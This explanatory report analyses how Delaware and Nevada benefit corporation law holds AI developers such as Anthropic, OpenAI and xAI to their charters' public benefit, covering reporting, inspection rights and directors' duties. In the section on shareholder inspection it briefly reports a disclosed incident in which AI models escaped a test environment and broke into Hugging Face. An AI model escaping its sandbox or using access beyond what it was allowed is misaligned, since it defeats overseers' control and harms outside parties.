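# How far benefit corporation law enforces a company's stated public benefit: Delaware, Nevada and the AI developers

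## What a benefit corporation is and what makes a company's promise binding

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company that has chosen, under a state statute, to pursue a public benefit as well as profit. It can pay dividends to its shareholders like any other company, but its charter, the founding document it files with the state, commits it to a public benefit, and its directors must consider that benefit when they run the company. Maryland passed the first such statute in 2010, and more than 40 states now have one. Delaware calls its version the public benefit corporation (PBC).

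Three developers of advanced AI have used the form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware PBC. OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT, is also a Delaware PBC, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, became a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status within about 14 months. A company's stated public benefit is the benefit to people or society that its charter says it will promote. Whether a court would hold such a company to that benefit depends on the benefit corporation statutes and on ordinary company law, which still applies to anything those statutes don't cover.

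### The company law underneath

American companies are formed under state law. Founders can incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and that state's law then governs the dealings between the company, its directors and its shareholders. Many choose Delaware. *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations* (Clark and Babson, 2012) reported that 63% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there. A company's charter is called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware and articles of incorporation in Nevada.

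Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board manages the company or appoints the executives who do. Directors are fiduciaries, which means they have to look out for someone else's best interests, in this case those of the company and its shareholders (Open Casebook, *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties*, 2024). The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and a court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and bars them from using their position to benefit themselves. It also requires them to keep the company within its charter, where a benefit corporation states its public benefit.

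Judges rarely examine whether a board decided well. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest decided properly, even if the decision later turns out badly. The rule protects a board that delays a product for six more months of testing, and also one that cuts the testing short to beat a competitor, as long as it breaks no law. If most of the directors have a personal stake in the outcome, the presumption can cease to apply, and they may have to show that the transaction was fair to the company.

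When directors breach a duty, the injured party is usually the company itself, but those same directors control its lawsuits. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder gains only through the value of the shares. The plaintiff also needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A Delaware company's charter may include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not of the duty of loyalty.

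### Why anyone wanted a new kind of company

By the late 2000s some founders and investors wanted companies that could put a social mission ahead of some of their profit, but they doubted that ordinary company law allowed it. William Clark, the Philadelphia lawyer who drafted the early benefit corporation statutes, explained this doubt in an article with Elizabeth Babson. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, struck down a defensive plan that Craigslist's two founders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to keep the site a largely free community service. The judge wrote that directors who choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders. The ruling came some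 months after Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute, so it cannot have prompted that law, but it became the standard citation for why the form was needed.

Thirty-three states had constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers or local communities alongside shareholders. Clark and Babson found these statutes inadequate because legislators had written them mainly to help boards fight off hostile takeovers, and courts had said little about their scope. The statutes also allowed directors to consider these groups but did not require it. Founders who had sold most of their shares to outside investors wanted a requirement on directors that shareholders could sue to enforce.

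The new form therefore had two jobs. It was to protect directors who favored the mission, and to compel directors who didn't.

Politicians promoted benefit corporation laws mostly as legal protection for companies that pursue goals besides profit. Brian Feldman, who sponsored Maryland's bill, promised in CNS Maryland's *Maryland legalizes socially conscious businesses* (2010) that companies could do good "without fear of being sued by their shareholders". David Bobzien, who sponsored Nevada's bill, told the Nevada Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2013) that officers of traditional corporations are often legally bound to maximize profit. That was an odd argument to make in Nevada, because the state is on Clark and Babson's list of those with a constituency statute, which already allowed directors to consider other interests. The bill required directors of benefit corporations to consider them.

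Thomas Joo, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks the protection was redundant everywhere. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, argues that the courts' famous sentences about shareholder profit were asides, unnecessary to their decisions, and that the business judgment rule already covers almost any generous decision. Joo's best example is Occidental Petroleum, whose board agreed to spend $50 million on a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged another $35 million to run it. Shareholders sued, and in 1991 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the business judgment rule protected the decision, without requiring proof that the museum would earn the company anything. In Joo's view, the Craigslist founders lost because the court reviews takeover defenses more strictly and because the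 founders had openly disclaimed any interest in making money.

Joo is persuasive about how much directors can get away with. But the concession about Craigslist leaves much of Clark and Babson's argument intact, because they were worried about companies that want to state openly that profit comes second, without having to present each decision as good for the shareholders in the long run. The protection is more useful to a company that advertises its mission than to one that keeps quiet about its motives, which gains little from it.

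The business judgment rule does not compel directors to act on interests other than shareholders'. Joo objects that benefit corporation statutes don't either, since they require directors only to consider those interests.

### Two families of statute

B Lab, a nonprofit that had begun certifying socially responsible companies in 2007, was the main force behind the new form. B Lab and Clark drafted Maryland's bill, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland's Benefit Corporation* (2010). The governor signed it on April 13, 2010, and it took effect that October. Within two years, six more states passed benefit corporation statutes, all drafted by Clark. His text became the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, and most states have copied it closely.

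Delaware wrote its own benefit corporation statute after eighteen months of talks with B Lab, according to *Social Enterprise Innovation* (Murray, 2014). Governor Jack Markell signed it on July 17, 2013, and it took effect two weeks later. Markell said companies could now build "dual purposes into their governing documents", as quoted in WHYY's *Delaware creates socially-conscious corporation law*. Nevada's governor had approved a benefit corporation bill that May, which took effect on January 1, 2014, according to the bill history of the Nevada Legislature (2013).

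The *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes adopts the model's main concepts and often its wording. Its rule on lawsuits, for instance, opens in nearly the same words as the model text in Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model*, and confines claims over the public benefit to a special action, the benefit enforcement proceeding. Nevada's chapter omits some provisions, including the post of "benefit director", which the model requires publicly traded companies to fill. The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code takes a different approach, which Murray describes as leaving more of the terms to each company. The table compares the two current statutes with the model as Murray summarized it.

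| | Model legislation | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | General benefit to society and the environment; a specific one is optional | Same as the model | At least one specific benefit, named in the charter |
| Outside standard for measuring it | Required | Required | Optional |
| Report | Every year, open to the public | Every year, open to the public | At least every two years, to shareholders |
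| Directors' task | Consider a list of interests | Consider a list of interests | Balance three sets of interests |

Murray preferred Delaware's design on the whole, because requiring a company to name a specific benefit gives its directors some guidance about priorities. B Lab also welcomed the Delaware statute, but its director of policy told Murray that the lack of an outside standard was the statute's biggest problem.

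Delaware's original statute, the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, required 90% of every class of shares to approve an existing company's conversion to a PBC, and required every PBC to include the label in its name. Delaware has since repealed both rules. Amendments in 2020 made conversion easier for publicly held companies in particular, as the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025) notes, and more Delaware companies have converted as a result.

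### What the status is not, and how many companies have it

People often confuse a benefit corporation with a "B Corp". A Certified B Corporation, or B Corp, is a business that has passed B Lab's private assessment of its social and environmental performance. It need not be a benefit corporation, or even a corporation, and a benefit corporation need not seek certification. B Lab grants or withholds the certificate under its own rules, while a company becomes a benefit corporation through its charter and remains one until it drops the status. The confusion dates back to the creation of the legal form. In 2010, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* on the bill to create the status described B Lab as an impartial third party that "certifies and rates benefit corporations", although Maryland law did not yet recognize any and B Lab had helped write the bill.

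A benefit corporation differs from a nonprofit in that it has investors who expect a return and pays tax under the same rules as other businesses. A nonprofit has no shareholders to receive its surplus, and state attorneys general supervise how it uses its money. OpenAI combines the two, with a nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation.

Nobody knows how many benefit corporations there are. The best attempt at a count is *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, published in August 2026 by the Grunin Center at New York University's law school. The report gives the number of states that offer the form as 41 in one place and 42 in another, plus the District of Columbia. It found usable public records in only 13 jurisdictions and confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations there. In mid-2013, Murray had found evidence of fewer than 300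 nationwide.

Colorado and New York account for about three-quarters of the 7,000. Only about 1,000 of Colorado's 3,057 companies were in good standing in April 2026, and excluding the lapsed ones brings the total below 5,000. But the count also omits Delaware and Nevada, neither of which offers a comprehensive public list. The Grunin Center expects Delaware to be one of the main hubs. A Delaware PBC may now leave the label out of its name, so an outsider may have to obtain a company's charter to find out whether it has the status.

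### Five conditions for a binding promise

A purpose in a charter can matter even if no judge ever enforces it. Murray argues this by citing William Allen, a former head of the Court of Chancery, who saw some virtue in standards of conduct that courts state but do not enforce, because most people like to think they live up to what society expects of them. A director who has read the company's purpose may take it seriously for that reason alone. Joo, however, writing about the supposed duty to enrich shareholders, argues that a duty is not meaningful in the legal sense if directors are immune when they breach it. The same reasoning applies to a duty toward the public.

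Both can be right, because a promise can influence a company without having legal force. A promise has legal force only if five conditions hold. No statute lists them, but they follow from how courts enforce obligations in general. Suppose a bakery's charter commits it to the public benefit of feeding the hungry in its town.

1. The wording must be definite enough to breach. If the charter promises a tenth of each day's bread to the local shelter, anyone can tell on which day the bakery broke its word. If it promises to be a good neighbor, the bakery can defend almost anything it does.
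2. Someone must have a duty to keep the promise. It makes a great difference whether the directors have to deliver the bread or only have to think about the shelter before they decide.
3. Someone must be entitled to sue. That could be the shelter, a shareholder or a public official, but it has to be a person with standing, and in practice also one with the money and the motive to go to court.
4. The court must have a remedy worth having. An order to deliver the bread would do, and so would damages large enough for the directors to notice. A bare finding that they were wrong may change nothing.
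5. There must be no easy exit. If the owners can strike the promise from the charter shortly before a delivery falls due, it binds them only for as long as they wish to keep it.

A promise can meet most of these conditions and still fail. Even the most precise wording does little for the shelter if only the bakery's owners can sue to enforce the promise and they would rather sell the bread.

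## The wording of the public benefit and the reports on it

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to identify "one or more specific public benefits", but it doesn't define "specific", and the charter need not promise anyone a particular good or service. The section defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on at least one category of persons, entities, communities or interests. The effect may be artistic, charitable, economic, medical, technological or of another kind. The only exclusion is for stockholders in their role as stockholders. A bakery could therefore name better pay for its staff as its public benefit, even if some of them own shares, but not higher dividends.

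Because economic effects count, most honest businesses already produce a public benefit in this sense. A bakery that sells decent bread at a fair price would probably qualify. The phrase about reducing negative effects suits AI developers especially well, because they can argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that people are better off if a careful company builds it. Under Section 362, every PBC is also intended to "operate in a responsible and sustainable manner", which is also undefined.

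### Nevada's general benefit and the outside standard

Nevada requires a benefit corporation to write less in its articles than Delaware does but, on paper, to do more. The articles need only state that the company is a benefit corporation, and the Nevada Revised Statutes then give it the purpose of creating general public benefit. That means a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole, from the company's business and operations, "as assessed against a third-party standard". A donation by the company's owner would probably not count, because it doesn't come from the business. The articles may add specific public benefits, such as improving human health or protecting the environment, but a company that names one must still pursue the general benefit.

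The phrase "taken as a whole" lets a company set harm in one place against good in another, and the third-party standard is supposed to provide a way to weigh them. The statute strictly limits who may write such a standard. The organization must have no material financial relationship with the company. Representatives of the businesses and industries it measures may fill no more than a third of the seats on its governing body, and those businesses may not be a material source of its funding. The organization must also take public comments for at least 30 days and publish its criteria and their weightings.

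The statute is much looser about what the standard has to require. The standard must cover a company's effects on its workforce, customers, community and environment, but there is no minimum score, and the company chooses which standard to use. Such standards also suit AI developers poorly. A standard built to compare companies of every kind will tend to cover wages, suppliers and electricity. The statute doesn't require it to cover whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, so a developer could earn a good score without anyone having checked.

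### Three charters and one risky release

| Company | State | Stated public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| xAI (until it gave up the status) | Nevada | to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", taken as a whole |

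Anthropic's wording has changed once. Willison (2026) compared charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware, and found that the earliest, from 2021, contained the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later one up to 2024 has the wording in the table. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the benefit in almost the same terms.

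OpenAI Group took its mission from the nonprofit that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's terms for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring, makes the two missions identical. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes the mission from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. The mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do.

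The purpose that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* reported for xAI is the Nevada definition, nearly word for word. The law would have given xAI that purpose even if its articles had not stated it.

Companies that aren't benefit corporations use similar language. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, and its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares this mission with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and finds them remarkably similar. The legal difference is that a PBC has to amend its charter to change its public benefit, while Google can rewrite a web page at any time. Missions kept outside a charter do change. OpenAI's nonprofit changed the mission statement in its tax returns six times over nine filings, according to Fortune (2026), and the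 2025 form no longer mentioned safety.

Suppose a developer has a new model that should earn it a billion dollars in its first year. Its testers report that the model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computer network, and that the filters meant to prevent this fail about one time in fifty. The developer releases the model anyway. Which facts would show that the developer had broken its charter?

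Under Anthropic's wording, a plaintiff would build the case on "responsibly", the one word in the sentence that describes conduct. Useful evidence would include the testers' report, proof that executives had read it, and signs that the company had skipped its usual checks or released a model of a kind that its competitors were holding back. Evidence of harm to hospitals would be of limited help, because Anthropic could reply that the same abilities also protect hospitals. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, people using Claude have found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic could add that the charter refers to the long term, which can't be judged by the time of a trial. And "responsibly" may add little to the statute, which already describes every PBC as intended to operate responsibly.

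Anthropic's stated public benefit includes developing advanced AI, so a decision to build and sell another model is, on its face, consistent with the charter. A plaintiff who thought the company should have stopped would be arguing against an activity the charter names as part of the benefit.

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits "all of humanity". No company could keep that promise if it were taken literally, so a court would probably read it as an aim, and the plaintiff would again have to argue about degrees. OpenAI could also argue that the mission concerns AGI and that the model in dispute isn't AGI. But OpenAI's wording is better for a plaintiff than Anthropic's in one respect, because it doesn't treat building the technology as the goal. The Open Letter stresses this point, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) goes further, arguing that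 in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete.

Those circumstances are set out in OpenAI's Charter, a policy document separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This is far more definite than the mission, since an outsider could at least tell whether OpenAI had stopped competing. The PBC has agreed to publish the Charter, but as Not For Private Gain points out, the commitment would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had urged OpenAI to use the PBC's certificate to define safe AGI and a benefit to all of humanity, but the agreement with California carried the nonprofit's mission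 over unchanged.

Under one stricter provision of OpenAI's certificate, the board may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. In the example, if the directors treated the release as a safety issue and their papers included the billion-dollar forecast, the forecast itself could be evidence of a breach, whatever happened to the hospitals afterward. But the provision's scope is unclear, because releasing a profitable model with a known risk is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

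The Nevada wording, which applied to xAI, is the broadest of the three and the hardest to breach with a single act. A plaintiff suing over a risky release would have had to show that the company's overall effect on society and the environment was not materially positive. Even a serious attack on a hospital might not have been enough to show that.

There are decent reasons to write a charter broadly, but they only count against technical thresholds, and a charter can be definite without those. Founders who set up a company in 2021 could not have known which misuse risks would matter five years later, and a numerical limit might by now forbid something harmless or permit something reckless. A board would soon regret having to amend the charter each time the technology changed. But a company could promise, for instance, never to release a model over the written objection of a named safety committee,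 and that promise would hold up quite well as the technology changed. Section 362 sets a minimum for what the charter must state but does not stop a company from stating more.

### What companies have to report

If the charter's words are too broad to test, regular reports might still show whether a company is trying. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must set out four things:

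- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success;
- an assessment of how well the company met its objectives.

The board chooses the goals and the measures, and the company assesses its own performance against them. It must give the resulting statement to shareholders, but it doesn't have to publish it or have an outsider check it. A company's charter or bylaws can require more, including yearly statements, publication and third-party certification. OpenAI has separately promised California that it will report to the public every year.

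Nevada requires more. A benefit corporation there must send each shareholder an annual report, within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year or together with its other annual report. It must also post the report on its website or, if it has no website, give a free copy to anyone who asks. The report must describe how the company pursued its general benefit and any specific ones, how far it succeeded and what got in the way. It must also explain how the company chose its third-party standard, apply that standard in the same way as in earlier years or give reasons for the change, and disclose any connection with the organization that wrote the standard.

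Nevada's most unusual requirement is that the board state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit, and describe any such failure. Delaware requires only an assessment of the company's success, which a skilled writer can make sound positive. A Nevada board that knows of a material failure must either admit it or sign a false statement, which could help a plaintiff later. But the statement only has to reflect the board's opinion, so directors who have convinced themselves that there was no material failure can say so in good faith.

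Nevada lets a benefit corporation assess its own compliance. It must use a standard set by a third party, but the statute expressly provides that no third party has to audit or certify the result. Press accounts have made these rules sound tougher than they are. The Decoder, for example, reported that xAI would need an outsider to assess its compliance every year. The company may also leave financial and proprietary information out of the version of its report that it posts online. The statute doesn't define "proprietary", and an AI developer could easily apply the word to the results of its safety tests. xAI appears to have published no report while it was a benefit corporation.

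Delaware's looser rule has an advantage here. A general standard of good corporate conduct measures the risks of AI poorly, and a Delaware board is free to adopt one designed for the purpose, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses or the number of serious incidents in a year. However, the board could also use that freedom to choose a lenient standard.

Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* in 2026 and says it will publish one every year. Delaware requires a report only half as often, and to a much narrower audience. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, provides the closing commentary. The report measures progress against five "pillars", which are listed on Anthropic's web page for the report. The first is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the second is making safe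 practice universal among developers and backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits.

These are descriptions of a good future, and most of them depend on governments and competitors as much as on Anthropic. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that Anthropic controls the outcome directly in some areas and needs partners in others. So a good or bad year for democracy is not evidence of whether Anthropic kept its promise. The foreword's examples are also weak evidence. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. That is a real benefit, but it is hard to judge without a target that the company set beforehand, or a matching count of the harm that people did with the same models. The 33,000 figure counts security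 flaws that people found, and the public is safer only once someone has fixed them.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes two academics on the difficulty. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and so may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more hopeful because a listed company has to answer investors' questions and wants their trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's governance structure. The incentive will probably bring out more information, but investors ask mostly about risks to the share price. They could long overlook a misuse risk that falls on strangers and never affects the company's accounts.

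### Whether companies file the reports

J. Haskell Murray looked for benefit reports a few years after the first laws passed. His study, published in 2015, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had produced the report their state required. These were mostly small, young companies, and some may not have known of the duty. The number of known benefit corporations has also grown more than twentyfold since 2013, so Murray's figure is a weak guide to the rate today. It does show how rarely these companies reported when the law required it but put nobody in charge of checking.

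Neither Delaware nor Nevada requires companies to send the reports to a state office. In Nevada, failure to deliver or post the report is a ground for a benefit enforcement proceeding, and because the reports are supposed to be online, a researcher could look for them one company at a time. Outsiders could not do this in Delaware, because a PBC has to send its statements only to its shareholders, who have no obligation to pass them on.

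### What a shareholder can inspect

A shareholder who suspects a breach will want the company's internal documents. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which also applies to PBCs, allows any shareholder, however small their stake, to demand a company's books and records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some credible basis for suspecting it.

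For a long time the statute did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes ordered a company to hand over emails when its formal documents told too little. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right. Section 220 now has a list, which includes:

- the charter and bylaws;
- minutes of shareholder meetings, communications to shareholders generally and annual financial statements, each for the past three years;
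- minutes of the board and its committees, and the materials they received in connection with their decisions;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get any other records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential.

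In the example of the risky model, the shareholder could obtain the slides that the board saw before it approved the release, but not the testers' messages to their managers, unless someone had put them in front of the board. These records are useful against directors who heard the warning and overrode it, but much less so against directors who never asked, because their minutes will show no warning. The shareholder could also obtain the company's benefit statements, which count as communications to shareholders. Because the right covers three years of these communications and a statement is due every two years, there may be only one.

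At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, belongs to the nonprofit. A shareholder of OpenAI Group can ask for the minutes of the PBC's board, but the committee's minutes are the nonprofit's records, and the nonprofit has no shareholders to ask for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". Two months after the disclosure, Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

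## What directors must do with the public benefit

A shareholder who has obtained the board's minutes still has to show that the directors broke a duty. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately act for the shareholders, while those of an ordinary Nevada company may also give weight to other groups. In *The Corrosion Critique of Benefit Corporations* (2021), McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls these rules "shareholder-only" and "stakeholder-optional". A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the company behaves. He calls the rule for benefit corporations "stakeholder-mandatory" because their directors must take other groups into account, by balancing the interests involved in Delaware and by considering them in Nevada.

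### Delaware's balancing duty

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's board to manage the company "in a manner that balances" three things:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests, meaning the money they make from their shares;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit that the charter names.

Directors must balance the three interests, but the statute doesn't define "balance" or rank the interests. A board could presumably give shareholders' financial interests nine-tenths of the weight and still claim to have balanced all three.

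In *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practicing lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) suggest that directors could aim for a competitive return for shareholders, a net positive effect on society and the environment, and a net positive effect on the benefit named in the charter. They concede that an aim as broad as society may be too vague to hold directors to, so they rely on the charter's benefit, which outsiders can check more easily. This works for their example of a company that promises nutritious meals for schoolchildren, but it works badly for a company that promises to benefit humanity, an aim no narrower than society. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people affected by the company are largely the same people its mission is meant to benefit, so directors mainly have to weigh those people's interests against shareholders' financial interests.

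Section 365(b) sets the test for any decision that involves the balance. It deems a director to have satisfied the duties owed to the company and its shareholders if the director is informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision meets the last condition if even one sensible person could have approved it, so a plaintiff can't win by showing that most would have refused. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo treat this test as the business judgment rule written into the statute, with irrationality as its outer limit. The test applies to each director separately, so one director's conflict of interest need not remove the others' protection.

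Since 2020, under Delaware's section 365(c), owning stock has not by itself given a PBC director a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. In an ordinary company, owning stock isn't by itself a conflict because it gives directors the same goal as the shareholders they serve. In a PBC, it gives them a personal stake in one of the three interests they are supposed to balance. Before 2020, a plaintiff could therefore have argued that a director with $50 million of stock had a conflict whenever profit and the public benefit called for different decisions.

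A later Delaware case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, helps explain why the 2020 amendment was sensible. A shareholder wanted directors to serve investors as owners of diversified portfolios, not just as owners of stock in one company. The judge pointed out that directors with large holdings in their own company would then have a conflict of interest, and might have to prove in court that their actions had not harmed the whole economy. Without the amendment, the founders of an AI developer could have had to prove that their actions had not harmed humanity. But the amendment also means that the directors with the strongest financial reason to release a risky model can count as disinterested when they vote on it.

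### Nevada's duty to consider

Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, the directors of a benefit corporation must consider the effects of "any action or inaction" on seven matters:

- the shareholders;
- the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers;
- customers, as beneficiaries of the company's public benefit;
- the community and society;
- the local and global environment;
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests, including the possibility that it would do best under its present owners;
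- the company's ability to achieve its general public benefit and any specific one.

Directors may also consider any other pertinent factor. McDonnell (2018), writing about the model legislation from which Nevada took this language, was struck by how broad the word "inaction" is, since there is always something a board isn't doing.

Nevada's duty is broad, but it demands less than Delaware's. A Nevada board could consider all seven matters, decide that six of them count against a release, and go ahead for the sake of the seventh. Delaware's verb, "balances", at least suggests that each interest should be able to affect the outcome. *A Strong First Step* (Dorff, 2026) reports that no court has issued a reported opinion on how directors must run a benefit corporation, so it is unknown whether a judge would treat the two verbs differently.

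Unlike section 365, Nevada law lets a company declare that a specific public benefit named in its articles outranks other interests. Without that declaration, directors need not put any interest first. A developer could name the prevention of AI-assisted crime as a specific benefit and state that it comes first. A revenue target would then be a weak justification for releasing a model that helps criminals.

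The option covers only a specific benefit, not the general one that the law gives every Nevada benefit corporation. The statute also leaves open where the company must state its intention, and what priority means when a tiny gain for the mission would cost the company a very large sum. xAI does not appear to have used the option, since the purpose the press reported was the general one.

Under Nevada's general company law, *NRS 78.138*, courts also presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and with a view to the company's interests. The benefit corporation chapter extends these presumptions to directors of benefit corporations and treats creating public benefit as in the company's best interests. It has no counterpart to Delaware's "person of ordinary, sound judgment" test. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Nevada's system as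 focusing on intentional misconduct and not second-guessing good-faith decisions.

### One release under both statutes

Suppose the developer whose billion-dollar model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network has seven directors, each with at least $20 million of the company's stock. The head of the safety team tells the board that the filters fail about one time in fifty, and asks for three months to improve them. A delay would mean missing the revenue target the company has given its investors, so after an hour's discussion the directors vote to release the model now.

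In Delaware, the directors would very probably have satisfied their duty. They were informed, because they had the testers' findings and heard the objection from the person best placed to make it. They took only an hour, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) Delaware's Supreme Court found a board uninformed after a meeting of about two hours. But those directors had approved the sale of their company with almost no information about whether the price was adequate, whereas this board knew exactly what the risk was.

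Under the 2020 rule, the directors' stock doesn't make them conflicted, so the remaining question is whether any person of sound judgment could have approved the release. The company's lawyers could easily argue that such a person might think hospitals can use the model to find their own weak points, a competitor will release something similar within weeks, or the revenue will pay for better filters. A judge who would have voted for the delay would still have to rule for the directors.

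The plaintiff could try to argue that the directors failed to balance the three interests. According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, such a suit can allege that the directors stopped pursuing one of the interests, or pursued it so weakly that they consciously disregarded it. The directors' best defense is that they spent an hour discussing the hospitals. They don't have to show that the discussion nearly changed their minds. OpenAI's directors would be in a weaker position if the release counted as a safety issue, because the company's certificate excludes shareholders' financial interests from the balance on such issues.

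The Nevada board would probably win too. Its discussion covered the shareholders, the customers and the community. It may have left out the environment and the suppliers' workforce, and a plaintiff who read the statute literally could call that a breach. But the plaintiff would have to overcome the presumption that the board was informed, and the omission would have nothing to do with the hospitals. A careful lawyer would have prevented the omission by attaching a one-page list of the seven matters to the board's papers.

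### When the directors would be in breach

If the directors spent the whole hour on revenue and nobody mentioned the hospitals, their decision would probably be acceptable in an ordinary company, since they studied the financial case with care. In a Delaware PBC, they would have considered only one of the three interests they must balance. They could hardly claim to have been informed about the other two, so they would lose the protection of section 365(b), and the plaintiff would have a good case that they never balanced the interests. In Nevada, they would have failed to meet the statute's only requirement.

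Evidence can rebut the presumption that a Nevada board was informed. JD Supra describes a 2014 case, *FDIC v. Jacobs*, in which a federal judge refused to rule for a former bank director before trial because the banking regulator had evidence of what the director had ignored. Winning damages is harder, because Nevada law requires a plaintiff to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Carelessness isn't enough, as Allen Matkins' *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient To Prove Liability In Nevada* explains.

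The silence about hospitals might be excusable if the chief executive had assured the directors that the filters worked. Nevada lets directors rely on reports from employees, advisers and committees they reasonably believe to be reliable, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. The directors might also never have heard about the release, because an AI developer's executives may approve a new model without asking the board. Nevada covers this case better than Delaware because its duty to consider extends to any officer who has discretion over a matter and can reasonably see that it may materially affect the public benefit. Delaware's section 365 imposes the balancing duty only on the board, so a plaintiff there would have to argue that the directors failed to balance when they left such releases to management.

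A personal side deal would be harder for the directors to defend, at least in Delaware. Suppose four of the seven directors own a data center business that will receive $40 million if the model launches by the end of the quarter. According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, a director is interested if a transaction brings the director a special material benefit that other stockholders don't get. The 2020 rule wouldn't protect these four, because it covers only interests in the PBC's own stock. With most of the board conflicted, a Delaware court would probably apply the entire fairness standard, which requires the directors to prove that the transaction was fair.

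It isn't clear what fairness means in a benefit corporation. Horton explains in *Terra Incognita* that in an ordinary company, the court looks only at the financial effect on shareholders. Horton thinks the court's job is harder in a benefit corporation. The data center contract might be a good bargain for the shareholders while the early launch is a bad one for the hospitals, and section 365 gives judges no method for weighing the two.

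Nevada law is more forgiving of directors. In *Guzman v. Johnson* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use an inherent fairness standard to rebut the business judgment rule, according to The National Law Review's *Inherent Fairness Standard Cannot Be Used To Rebut The Business Judgment Rule*. The shareholder would need other evidence that the four directors acted in bad faith. Even with that evidence, the directors might have met their duty to consider, since a director with $40 million at stake can still consider all seven matters on the list.

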